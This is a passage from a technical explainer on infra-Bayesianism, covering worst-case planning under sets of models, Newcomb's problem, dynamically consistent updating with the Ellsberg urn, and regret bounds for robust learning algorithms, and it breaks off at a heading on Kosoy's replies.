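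The agent does not know in advance which law holds, and several can be true at once. If the lift's success probability is always at least 0.4, then "p is at least 0.2" and "p is at least 0.4" are both true. Under the first law, the agent can guarantee 0.81 per delivery by taking the ramp. Under the second, it can guarantee 0.87 by waiting. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every law must earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. Such an agent would therefore average at least about 0.87 here, whereas a robust agent with only the first law would keep taking the ramp.

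The sets can be any convex sets, which is useful when the agent knows only one fact about an outcome. For example, a law might require only that an attempt to go up the ramp succeeds at least 95% of the time, and place no constraint on the results of taking the lift. Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm for robust MDPs uses laws of roughly this form. For each state and time step, such a law has one recommended action and one inequality that constrains the action's results. They prove that every robust MDP in their class has a substitute of this kind, and that low regret on the substitute implies low regret on the original.

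Like infra-Bayesianism, robust planning can use arbitrary convex sets, since the robust Bellman equation works for all of them. Infra-Bayesianism is new in that the agent learns about such sets from its own experience.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Aryal and colleagues note that robust MDPs typically use a model of the environment that does not depend on the agent's policy. A law instead gives each policy its own credal set, so it can represent other agents who predict what the policy will do.

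The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. We assume the predictor is always right.

An ordinary maximin agent that treats the prediction as unknown takes both boxes. Diffractor and Vanessa correct this with what they call the Nirvana trick, in which the agent assigns infinite reward to any outcome where its action contradicts the prediction. Nature, which minimizes the agent's reward, then never chooses a false prediction.

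| Choice | Reward if the predictor expects one box | Reward if the predictor expects two | Ordinary worst case | Worst case with the Nirvana trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes only the opaque box and gets the million. The infinite reward never appears in practice, so experience cannot contradict it. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes a less artificial version in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which means the false prediction is impossible. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the result is the same.

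The method can fail if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. An agent that finds the second box empty cannot show that this prediction was wrong, so nature can leave the box empty whatever the agent's policy is. One remedy Kosoy suggests is to add a small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction, so that a false prediction can be exposed. Kosoy considers adding such randomness on purpose somewhat "hacky".

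### Does the agent assume the worst about everything?

Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent can act usefully while planning for the worst, because it has a prior over laws and takes the worst case only within each law. A person who planned for the worst without such laws would have to plan for a stroke in the next few seconds. If one of the agent's laws puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, the agent can learn that law and plan accordingly. It treats something as adversarial only if no law it can learn constrains it.

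If the prior gives law Λ_i the weight w_i, the value of a policy is

Σ w_i × (worst-case value of the policy under Λ_i).

A discussion below Diffractor and Vanessa's post considers an agent that plays a gambling game and knows that a meteor might kill it. Suppose one law describes the ordinary game and another allows anything, including the meteor. The agent can play or say goodbye to its friends, with these invented values:

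| Action | Ordinary law | Meteor law | Value with weights of 95% and 5% | Worst case over both laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.1 |

With the prior, the agent plays. It would say goodbye only if the meteor law had a weight above about 89%, whereas without a prior it would always say goodbye. A law under which every action has the same value does not affect the agent's choice, however bad that value is.

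Kosoy explains on AXRP that the agent can also combine the prior and the laws into one credal set, which contains every average made by picking one distribution from each law and weighting them by the prior. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore still a maximin agent, but its set is smaller than if it had pooled the laws. Suppose two laws have equal weight, and the chance that the lift comes on the first wait is between 0.2 and 0.3 under one and between 0.4 and 0.6 under the other. Averaging gives a range from 0.3 to 0.45, while pooling gives a range from 0.2 to 0.6. As the agent observes more, it can shift weight between laws, although Bayes' rule alone is not enough to update sets of distributions consistently.

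Laws are used because some things have no meaningful probability, so it may seem odd to assign probabilities to the laws themselves. One way to obtain such a prior is to start with one that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that describes it only in part. An alternative is to do without the prior and require low regret on every law separately.

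Kosoy's reply shows that the agent need not be paralysed by every imaginable disaster, but how cautious it is depends on its laws. If no law with substantial weight limits a danger, and some action would reduce the harm, the agent can be as pessimistic as a robust agent whose uncertainty set is too large.

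## How should an agent with a set of models update its beliefs?

An obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it separately. An agent that does this may be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it abandons the plan it judged best at the start even though nothing unforeseen has happened. With a single prior, Bayes' rule guarantees dynamic consistency, which *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) calls the primary justification for the rule.

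### The Ellsberg urn

The standard example adapts an urn from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work on ambiguity. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent bets on red or blue and wins 1 if the bet is right.

Let β be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − β. A plan to bet on blue wins with probability β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3, whatever β is. A plan to bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which may be as low as 1/3. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

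Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of blue becomes β/(1/3 + β), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The worst case is 0 for blue and 1/3 for red, so the agent switches to red.

An agent that always switches in effect follows the plan of betting on red, which guarantees only 1/3 of a win over the whole game. If it foresaw the switch, it would give up almost 1/3 of a win to commit itself to betting on blue in advance.

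After the news, the worst case for a bet on blue is an urn with no blue balls. But 60 of the 90 balls in that urn are yellow, so the agent would probably have won without having to bet. Conditioning each distribution separately discards this fact. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) describes how this loses both how strongly each distribution predicted the observation and how much reward the agent could have expected if it had observed something else.

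### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both pieces of information by replacing each probability distribution with an affine measure, written (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. The value of a reward function f is

λE_μ[f] + b.

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. Suppose the agent then observes an event. Let L be 1 in the outcomes where the event happens and 0 in the others, and let g be the reward the agent would get in those other outcomes. Aryal and colleagues write the update as

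(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The first part removes the outcomes that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling the rest to sum to 1. The second part adds the expected reward from the excluded outcomes to the offset. For the urn, the event is "not yellow" and g is 1:

| Blue balls | Measure left on red | Measure left on blue | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
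|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst cases are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue, as they were before the draw, so the agent stays with blue. Without the offset, they would be 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and the agent would still switch to red.

The method works in general because the updated value of f equals the original value of the complete plan "f if the event happens, g otherwise". The agent is still comparing complete plans, so its ranking of them cannot change.

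An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of affine measures, scaled so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. Diffractor and Vanessa want two sets to count as the same hypothesis if no choice could distinguish them, so the full definition also adds every affine measure that would never change a worst case. In calculations, the agent needs only the corner points of the set. For the urn, these are the first and last rows of the table, since the middle row is their average. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update is linear, so it never creates new corners.

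### Renormalisation and Bayes' rule

After an update, the values may no longer run from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent knows that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue, so that β lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The offset, 2/3 − β, is then at least 1/6, and even a bet that never pays has a value of 1/6. If V(f) is the worst-case value of f after the update, renormalisation replaces it with

(V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)).

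Betting on blue is then worth (2/3 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 0.6, and betting on red is worth (1/2 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 0.4. Renormalisation never changes which bet is better. Conditioning each model separately gives worst cases of 0.33 for blue and 0.4 for red, so the agent would switch to red in this version too.

If the agent has only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The offset is then a single number c, and V(f) = E_μ[Lf] + c. Subtracting V(0) removes c, and V(1) − V(0) is the probability of the event, which leaves

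E_μ[Lf] / P(event).

This is the ordinary conditional expectation. For example, if the agent knows that there are 30 balls of each colour, either bet is worth (2/3 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The reward for yellow has no effect, because it adds the same amount to both bets. With several distributions, this amount differs between them, so it can affect which one is the worst case.

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses updates each one in this way and multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its own value of V(1) − V(0). Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the original urn, in which β is unknown, and to an urn with 30 balls of each colour. V(1) − V(0) is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second, so the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 after normalising. If a hypothesis's worst case doesn't depend on what the agent could still win or lose, V(1) equals V(0) and its weight becomes 0.

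### What the agent would have done otherwise

The rules of the urn game fix the reward for yellow. In most problems, the reward in the excluded branch also depends on the agent's own policy there. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments possible:

- Copy: the agent gets 1 if its answer matches the coin, and 0 otherwise.
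- Reverse heads: if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Answer if the coin lands tails | Answer if it lands heads | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
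| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that conditions each environment separately is indifferent between them. The infra-Bayesian agent adds an offset of 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse heads, so it says "tails".

If the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25, and it does better to answer "heads" after heads. To update correctly, the agent has to know what it would have done in a situation that did not arise. adamShimi notes that the update rule does not solve the problem of calculating the reward from such situations.

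### Making the set rectangular

Economists met the same conflict earlier. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) still condition each prior separately but restrict the set of priors. They assume that an agent applies the maximin rule at every stage and ignores branches that did not occur, and they prove that it is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it conditions each prior separately. A set is rectangular here if it contains every combination of its probabilities for the next observation with its conditional probabilities for what follows. Robust planning uses the same condition, which is why robust value iteration avoids this conflict.

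The urn's set is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue given "not yellow" lies between 0 and 2/3, but the two rise together because both increase with the number of blue balls. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original also contains a distribution in which "not yellow" has probability 1 and blue has probability 0. That distribution describes an urn with 90 red balls, although the agent knows there are only 30.

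With this larger set, the plan to bet on blue guarantees 0 and the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent chooses red at the start and keeps to it. The agent is consistent, but it has given up a plan that would have guaranteed 2/3 with the real urn. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in their own version of the example. They also argue that the set of priors need not be a list of the urns the agent thinks possible, because it also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from later choices.

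Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If someone first told the agent whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the remaining balls could be any mixture of blue and yellow. Rectangular sets are also natural when the agent is uncertain about each step separately. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a random walk where the agent knows only that the probability of going up lies in some interval, and the interval is the same at every step.

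### Updating only some of the distributions

Hanany and Klibanoff consider what happens if yellow pays nothing. In that case, planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3 and planning to bet on blue guarantees 0, so red is the better plan. But once the agent learns the ball is not yellow, the rest of the game is the same as when yellow pays 1. An agent that looks only at the rest of the game must make the same bet in both cases, so in one of them it departs from its best plan.

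They apply Bayes' rule to only a subset of the distributions, which depends on the problem. When yellow pays 1, the agent can keep only the distributions with at least 30 blue balls. The worst-case probability is then 1/2 for blue and 1/3 for red. When yellow pays nothing, the agent can keep only the distributions with at most 30 blue balls, which favours red.

Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to rule out using the single distribution with exactly 30 blue balls in both cases, which might seem to work because it makes the agent indifferent between red and blue. In this urn, the third option could be a payment of 0.55 whenever the ball is not yellow. The best plans stay the same, but the agent will now stick with blue only if every remaining distribution gives blue a conditional probability of at least 0.55, and with red only if every one gives blue at most 0.45, so no distribution can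 serve in both cases.

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies an older rule, maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the urn example, it keeps only the distribution with 60 blue balls and no yellow ones, so the agent bets on blue. That bet is right when drawing a yellow ball pays 1 but wrong when it pays nothing. The paper also axiomatises rules that fix an outcome for the case where the event does not happen, and the infra-Bayesian update follows the same idea.

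According to Epstein and Schneider, the set of models in Hansen and Sargent's robust control also depends, after each observation, on the policy that was optimal at the start, so the agent carries that policy out. Its ranking of other policies can still change.

### Accepting inconsistency

Separate conditioning, also known as full Bayesian updating or the generalised Bayes rule, is still widely used. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives it from axioms about choice. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a method for neural networks that uses a related rule, applying Bayes' rule to every combination of several priors and several likelihoods. Beliefs updated by such methods do not depend on any reward, so an agent can use them for many tasks.

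The worst cases it gives are also correct for an agent that starts deciding after the observation. If someone with no earlier plan walks in after the announcement that the ball is not yellow, betting on red guarantees them at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while betting on blue guarantees them nothing.

But separate conditioning can leave the agent less certain than before. Before the draw, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, and afterwards it lies between 1/3 and 1. The range for blue stays at 0 to 2/3. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, note that this kind of updating cannot produce "constriction", where the new bounds on an event's probability are sure to fall inside the old ones. Under the distribution that gives the event its lowest probability, that probability is an average over the possible observations, so at least one observation must leave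 it as low or lower.

An agent that accepts inconsistency also needs a way to settle conflicts between its earlier and later preferences. It could plan around its future switches, but in the urn game this guarantees it 1/3. Hill (2020) argues that the usual formal definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that under a better definition dynamic consistency does not conflict with ambiguity.

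### Beliefs that depend on rewards

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps every distribution and follows its original plan, but its updated beliefs depend on the reward function. Suppose yellow pays y, between 0 and 1. Planning to bet on red guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, and planning to bet on blue guarantees 2y/3, so blue is the better plan only when y is above 0.5. Even after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent will therefore bet on red if yellow would have paid 0.4, and on blue if it would have paid 0.6.

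The difference is even clearer after renormalisation. If yellow would have paid 1, the agent values every remaining bet as though the chances were 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue. If yellow would have paid nothing, it values them as though the ball were certainly red. The evidence about the ball is the same in both cases, so these numbers are not estimates of how likely each colour is. If its reward function changes, the agent cannot reuse them and has to repeat the update from the original set of models.

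A critic can object that the reward for yellow is irrelevant once yellow is impossible, a principle that Epstein and Schneider build into their axioms. But the agent's first ranking of plans already depended on the combination of rewards across branches, because betting on blue offsets the uncertainty about yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff credit the economist Mark Machina with the general point that, when preferences are not separable across events, an agent can be consistent only if its later preferences depend on more than the event it has observed. A Bayesian's preferences are separable, so a Bayesian can be consistent without this.

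Keeping to a plan is especially valuable when someone else can predict it. adamShimi illustrates this with the Parfit's hitchhiker thought experiment. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will drive them to the city for a payment on arrival, but only if the traveller seems likely to pay. Suppose surviving is worth 1, paying costs 0.1, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, while a policy of not paying is worth 0.01. On arrival, a traveller who thinks only about what happens next prefers not to pay, because 1 is more than 0.9. The infra-Bayesian update keeps each policy's probability of rescue, 0.99 or 0.01, as a scale factor, so the traveller still compares 0.891 with 0.01 and pays. This works only if the traveller does not renormalise the two policies separately, because doing so would remove the scale factors.

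The case for consistency is weaker if the agent reasons better later than it did at the start. Its initial plan may rest on a calculation it had no time to finish, or on a set of models that left out something important. The update rule keeps the agent committed to its original set of models even if that set was a bad one.

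## What can an agent learn when no hypothesis describes the world fully?

An agent can update its laws consistently and still earn little reward. To show that an agent will do well, theorists prove bounds on its regret. In infra-Bayesianism, regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of what it could guarantee if it knew which law was true.

### Regret against a law

Suppose a shop orders its stock each day from one of two suppliers. The usual supplier always earns it 0.5. An order from a new supplier earns 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The shop considers two laws:

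- Reliable: orders from the new supplier arrive with a probability of at least 0.8, which may change from day to day.
- Unreliable: they arrive with a probability of exactly 0.4.

If the shop knew that the reliable law was true, it could guarantee 0.8 a day by using the new supplier. Under the unreliable law, the best it can guarantee is 0.5. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy against a law over T rounds as

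max over environments that obey the law of [T × V − expected total reward],

where V is the best reward per round that the law lets the agent guarantee. If the reliable law is true and the shop stays with its usual supplier for 100 days, its regret is 30. If it uses the new supplier and 95% of the orders arrive, it earns 15 more than the benchmark.

Both laws are infra-bandits, meaning that each action's set of possible distributions is the same in every round. Matolcsi shows in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that an agent can always learn such laws. It tries every action occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. If a true law guarantees 0.8 for some action, that action's average will be at least about 0.8 after enough trials. Nature can make another action look better for a while, but the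 agent drops that action once its average falls below 0.8. The agent's overall average therefore can't end up much below 0.8.

As with the delivery robot, an agent with low regret against every law matches the benchmark set by the most favourable true law, so it also takes advantage of a favourable world. If a law gives each action a single distribution, regret against it equals ordinary regret. Adding more specific laws therefore raises the benchmark in favourable worlds but also gives the agent more to learn.

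### Why hindsight is too demanding a benchmark

Work on adversarial learning usually compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that an agent can't match this benchmark on long tasks if it can't see its opponent's actions. In their example, which works like a combination lock, the agent makes H choices between two options in each episode and earns the high reward only if every choice matches a fixed, hidden combination. Each choice moves the agent to one of two states, but the opponent swaps the states at random, so the agent can't tell a right choice from a wrong one and learns only at the end of the episode whether it has succeeded.

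With 20 choices there are about a million combinations, and each episode tests only one. The best policy in hindsight opens the lock every time, so regret against it grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first million episodes. With H choices, regret after K episodes is at least on the order of the smaller of √(2^H × K) and K.

The maximin benchmark is very low here. An opponent that picked a new combination at random for every episode would leave any policy with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the guaranteed value is close to zero. The difficulty would return if the agent's hypothesis class contained a separate law for each combination, because the true law would then guarantee that some policy succeeds every time.

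### Deciding what to try

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action leads to. In each round, it has to balance earning a good reward against testing that estimate.

This requires a measure of how far the estimate is from a law. Suppose the estimate puts the probability of an event between 0.4 and 0.5, and a law allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6. No data that fit the estimate can refute the law, so the distance from the estimate to the law should be zero, even though the two sets differ. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

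D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

Here D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 − Σ √(μ(x)ν(x)). In the example, the distance from the estimate to the law is 0. The distance from the law to the estimate is 0.16, because the law allows a probability of 0.2 and the estimate does not.

Next, the agent chooses an action. Suppose the shop estimates that the new supplier's orders arrive with probability 0.4, and it uses that supplier with probability q. If the estimate is right, this costs the shop 0.1q a day. If the reliable law is true, the shop is missing out on much more, but it will also learn from its orders that the estimate is wrong.

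The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient combines these considerations. An imaginary opponent gives each law M a weight w(M), with a total of at most 1, to make the agent's weighted shortfall as large as possible. The opponent must keep the weighted squared distance from the estimate to the laws within a limit ε². The agent chooses its action probabilities p to minimise the result:

dec = min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) × [V(M) − expected reward under the estimate],

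subject to Σ w(M) × expected D²(estimate → M) ≤ ε².

The squared distance from the estimate to the reliable law is 0.088 when the shop uses the new supplier and 0 when it uses the usual one. Its expected value is therefore 0.088q, where q is the probability that the shop uses the new supplier. The table shows the result for ε² = 0.01. The opponent puts as much weight as it can on the reliable law and the rest on the unreliable one.

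| Probability of using the new supplier | Largest weight on the reliable law | Weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 58% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The shop should use the new supplier about 58% of the time. If ε² is only 0.0001, using it 6% of the time is enough, and the shortfall drops to 0.012.

An earlier coefficient, for ordinary models, excluded every model beyond a fixed distance from the estimate. In the robust setting, Appel and Kosoy could not prove a regret guarantee for the excluded models. With weights instead of a cutoff, a law at twice the permitted squared distance still counts for half.

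### A prediction market as an estimator

Appel and Kosoy prove that the algorithm's regret against any true law in its class is at most

2T × dec + α + 2Tδ.

Here dec is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate, with ε = √(β/T). The number β limits the total squared distance from the agent's estimates to the true law, and α limits the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. After each round, the algorithm excludes any law whose total distance from the past estimates exceeds β. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, as it is for the shop's estimate, the first term grows only as √T when β is fixed.

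The bound needs α because an estimate can agree with a true law and still be too optimistic. Suppose the law is that an action earns at least 0.7, the action really earns 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9. The distance from the estimate to the law is zero, yet the agent keeps expecting more than it gets.

To keep both numbers small, Appel and Kosoy generate the estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor, and the market's odds are the agent's estimate. Suppose the odds put the chance of an order arriving at 0.4. The bettor for the reliable law bets according to 0.8, the closest probability its law allows. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.50 if the order arrives and by 0.67 if it doesn't. On average, its wealth stays the same if the market's odds are correct and grows by 33% if the true chance is 0.8.

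The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true law can't keep making a profit, because it would end up with more than all the wealth, so the odds have to move towards the law. With N laws, each bettor starts with a share 1/(2N) of the wealth, and β is ln(2N/δ). For 1,000 laws and δ = 0.01, β is 12.2. Doubling the number of laws adds only 0.7.

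Almost all the remaining wealth belongs to a pessimistic bettor, which bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. In each round, the algorithm multiplies its wealth by

1 + s × (predicted reward − actual reward),

where s is a small stake of √(ln 2 / T). This bettor starts with about half the wealth, so it can do no more than roughly double it. If the estimates were persistently too optimistic, it would exceed that limit. As a result, α grows only as √T.

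The coefficient also separates problems that an agent can learn from those it can't, where "learn" means that regret grows no faster than T^p for some p < 1. The agent can learn if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The theory is less exact about how fast an agent can learn. For example, if the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as T^(1/2), ignoring the difficulty of estimation.

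### Bounds for tasks with several steps

A round can also be a whole episode, in which case the "action" is the policy for the episode. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of about

H × √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was

H² × (SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The earlier bound has an extra factor of H because Tian and colleagues allow a total reward of up to H per episode. After adjusting for this, the new bound is lower only once T exceeds about S⁷A, if the hidden constants are similar. With 10 states and 5 actions, that is 50 million episodes.

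Unlike Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, Tian and colleagues' is also computationally efficient. It can't estimate the transition probabilities, because it doesn't see the opponent's actions, so it estimates the value of each state and learns separately in each one which actions work well. Since the opponent may change its behaviour, the algorithm gives extra weight to recent data. If G measures this emphasis, one part of the regret grows as √(GT) and another as T/G. The total grows most slowly when G is proportional to T^(1/3), and it then grows as T^(2/3).

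*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two bounds also use different benchmarks. In Appel and Kosoy's benchmark, nature can respond to the agent's action, while in Tian and colleagues' both sides move at once. In the two-door example, the agent cannot guarantee any reward under the first benchmark but can guarantee one half the time under the second. The first benchmark suits a supra-MDP but is too easy to meet in a game with simultaneous moves.

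The same paper proposes a benchmark that rises when the opponent is not fully adversarial, without needing a list of laws. It takes the worst case in each state, but only over the policies that the opponent actually used. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this benchmark is the same as ordinary regret. The paper's efficient algorithm has regret that grows as √T against a fixed opponent and T^(2/3) in the worst case.

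*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the worst case was hard to improve. In a version of the paper's example, a state has a loss of 0 on each of its first 990,000 visits and 1 on each of the next 10,000. An estimate that averages over all past visits puts the total loss over those last 10,000 visits at about 50, when it is actually 10,000. Discarding old data sooner lets the estimate catch up faster but makes it noisier.

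Their new algorithm achieves √T regret even in the worst case, against both Tian and colleagues' benchmark and the stricter one. It keeps many candidate tables of state values and learns which ones to rely on. There can be as many as (HT + 1)^S tables, where S now counts the states at all steps together. With ten states in total, five steps and 1,000 episodes, that is about 10^37. Nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm with the same guarantee.

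### Linear bandits and an efficient algorithm

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a simpler problem that has led to more progress on computation. The problem has only one state, and each law restricts an action's outcomes through linear equations. Kosoy's regret bound grew with the square of Z, the number of dimensions needed to describe the laws. Appel and Kosoy's bound grows in proportion to Z, so it is about ten times lower when Z is ten. Their algorithm for this problem is not efficient either.

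Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for a special case where the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. The algorithm starts by guessing a small set of average outcomes that nature can produce. It then repeatedly plays the action with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes outside the set. If the outcomes stay close to the set, the agent earns about as much as it expected. If their average strays too far, the algorithm enlarges the set and chooses again. It needs only about log T enlargements, and it never has to learn about options that nature doesn't use.

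This special case seems close to the limit of what is tractable. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is hard.

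### Traps

All these guarantees rely on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. The shop can change supplier tomorrow, and an episodic task starts again. In Matolcsi's example of a trap, which is like the earlier one with two doors, the agent's first move takes it to heaven or hell forever. The example has two environments, which differ only in which gate leads where.

Every policy has regret of at least half the largest possible loss in at least one of them, however long the agent acts. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies makes regret, as a share of the largest possible loss, shrink to zero under every law in the class as γ approaches 1. This class is therefore not learnable.

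Using sets of distributions does not solve the problem, because a single environment is also a law. The agent could merge the two environments into one law that allows either arrangement, but that law would guarantee nothing whichever gate the agent chose. The agent's regret against it would therefore be zero, and the law would give no reason to prefer either gate.

Kosoy has proved that laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does. The tiger example does not meet this condition, since no policy can bring the tigers back. Matolcsi notes that the real world is full of such traps, "most notably death", and calls them a big open question for classical learning theory as well.

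### Bad habits that low regret allows

Even without traps, low regret against every law does not ensure sensible behaviour in a world that the laws describe poorly. Matolcsi gives the example of a policy that takes a bad action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that each bad action adds 1 to the agent's loss and each observed 1 adds 3. The agent's actions don't affect what it observes, and its laws are infra-bandits, which here can only limit the chance of a 1 at each step.

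If a law limits that chance to 0.9, the pattern soon breaks. The agent takes the bad action at most about 20 times on average, which is negligible over a long life. If a law allows a 1 with certainty, nature can keep the pattern going forever. The agent then loses 2.5 per step, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the action, but nature could have made it lose 3 by showing a 1 every time. The flawed policy therefore has low regret against every law, even though it would take the bad action forever in a world that really alternates.

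A larger class could include a law for the alternating pattern, but an agent could still react badly to another pattern, such as a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. A partial description of this pattern is enough to help. For example, the agent could add a law that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always have a 0, with no limits on the rest. About 61% of positions are square-free, and the law leaves open the 67% that are divisible by neither 4 nor 9.

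| Law | Worst average loss for an agent that always takes the good action | Average loss if nature shows the square-free pattern and the agent responds with the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on the observations | 3 | 2.82 |
| Always 0 at positions divisible by 4 or 9 | 2 | 2.82 |

Under the new law, an agent with the bad habit loses 0.82 more per step than it has to, so a policy with low regret can't have the habit. The new law does not predict the whole sequence, but the actual sequence is only 0.18 per step better for the agent than the worst one the law allows, which is less than the agent loses by taking the bad action. With no limits on the observations, the difference is 1.18, which is enough to hide the mistake.

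### The hot stove

Matolcsi turns this into a story about an agent that has learned only that a hot stove always burns its hand. It expects the worst of everything else. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, so it keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so nature could not have arranged them just to trick it. No law it has learned explains such luck, and it "might as well celebrate" by touching the stove.

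A regret bound limits only the total loss, so if the world is much more favorable than every law the agent knows, the agent can waste the difference and still meet the bound. Matolcsi acknowledges that the story is somewhat unfair, because a law that explained most of the good luck would restore the agent's caution.

One proposed remedy is a family of laws such as "the stove always burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per step", for many values of c. The average is hard to define. If it covers a fixed number of steps, a world whose runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer violates every such law.

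If the average covers the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on the discount factor, and Matolcsi shows why this is a problem. Suppose that, under some law, the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold. An agent that lives for 100 steps would need 50 burns to test this, and one that lives for 10,000 steps would need 5,000. The test takes half the agent's life however long it lives, whereas a fixed 50 burns would take a smaller share of a longer life. Learnability requires that long-lived agents lose little by exploring, so it fails here.

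The Morse code messages that promise a reward for bad actions can also deceive an agent that chooses the best policy for a prior over laws, instead of any policy with low regret, if that prior is contrived enough. The agent reasons that if nature were free to control the observations, it would have used them to do harm, so the messages must come from a law that requires the promise to be true.

### Kosoy's replies

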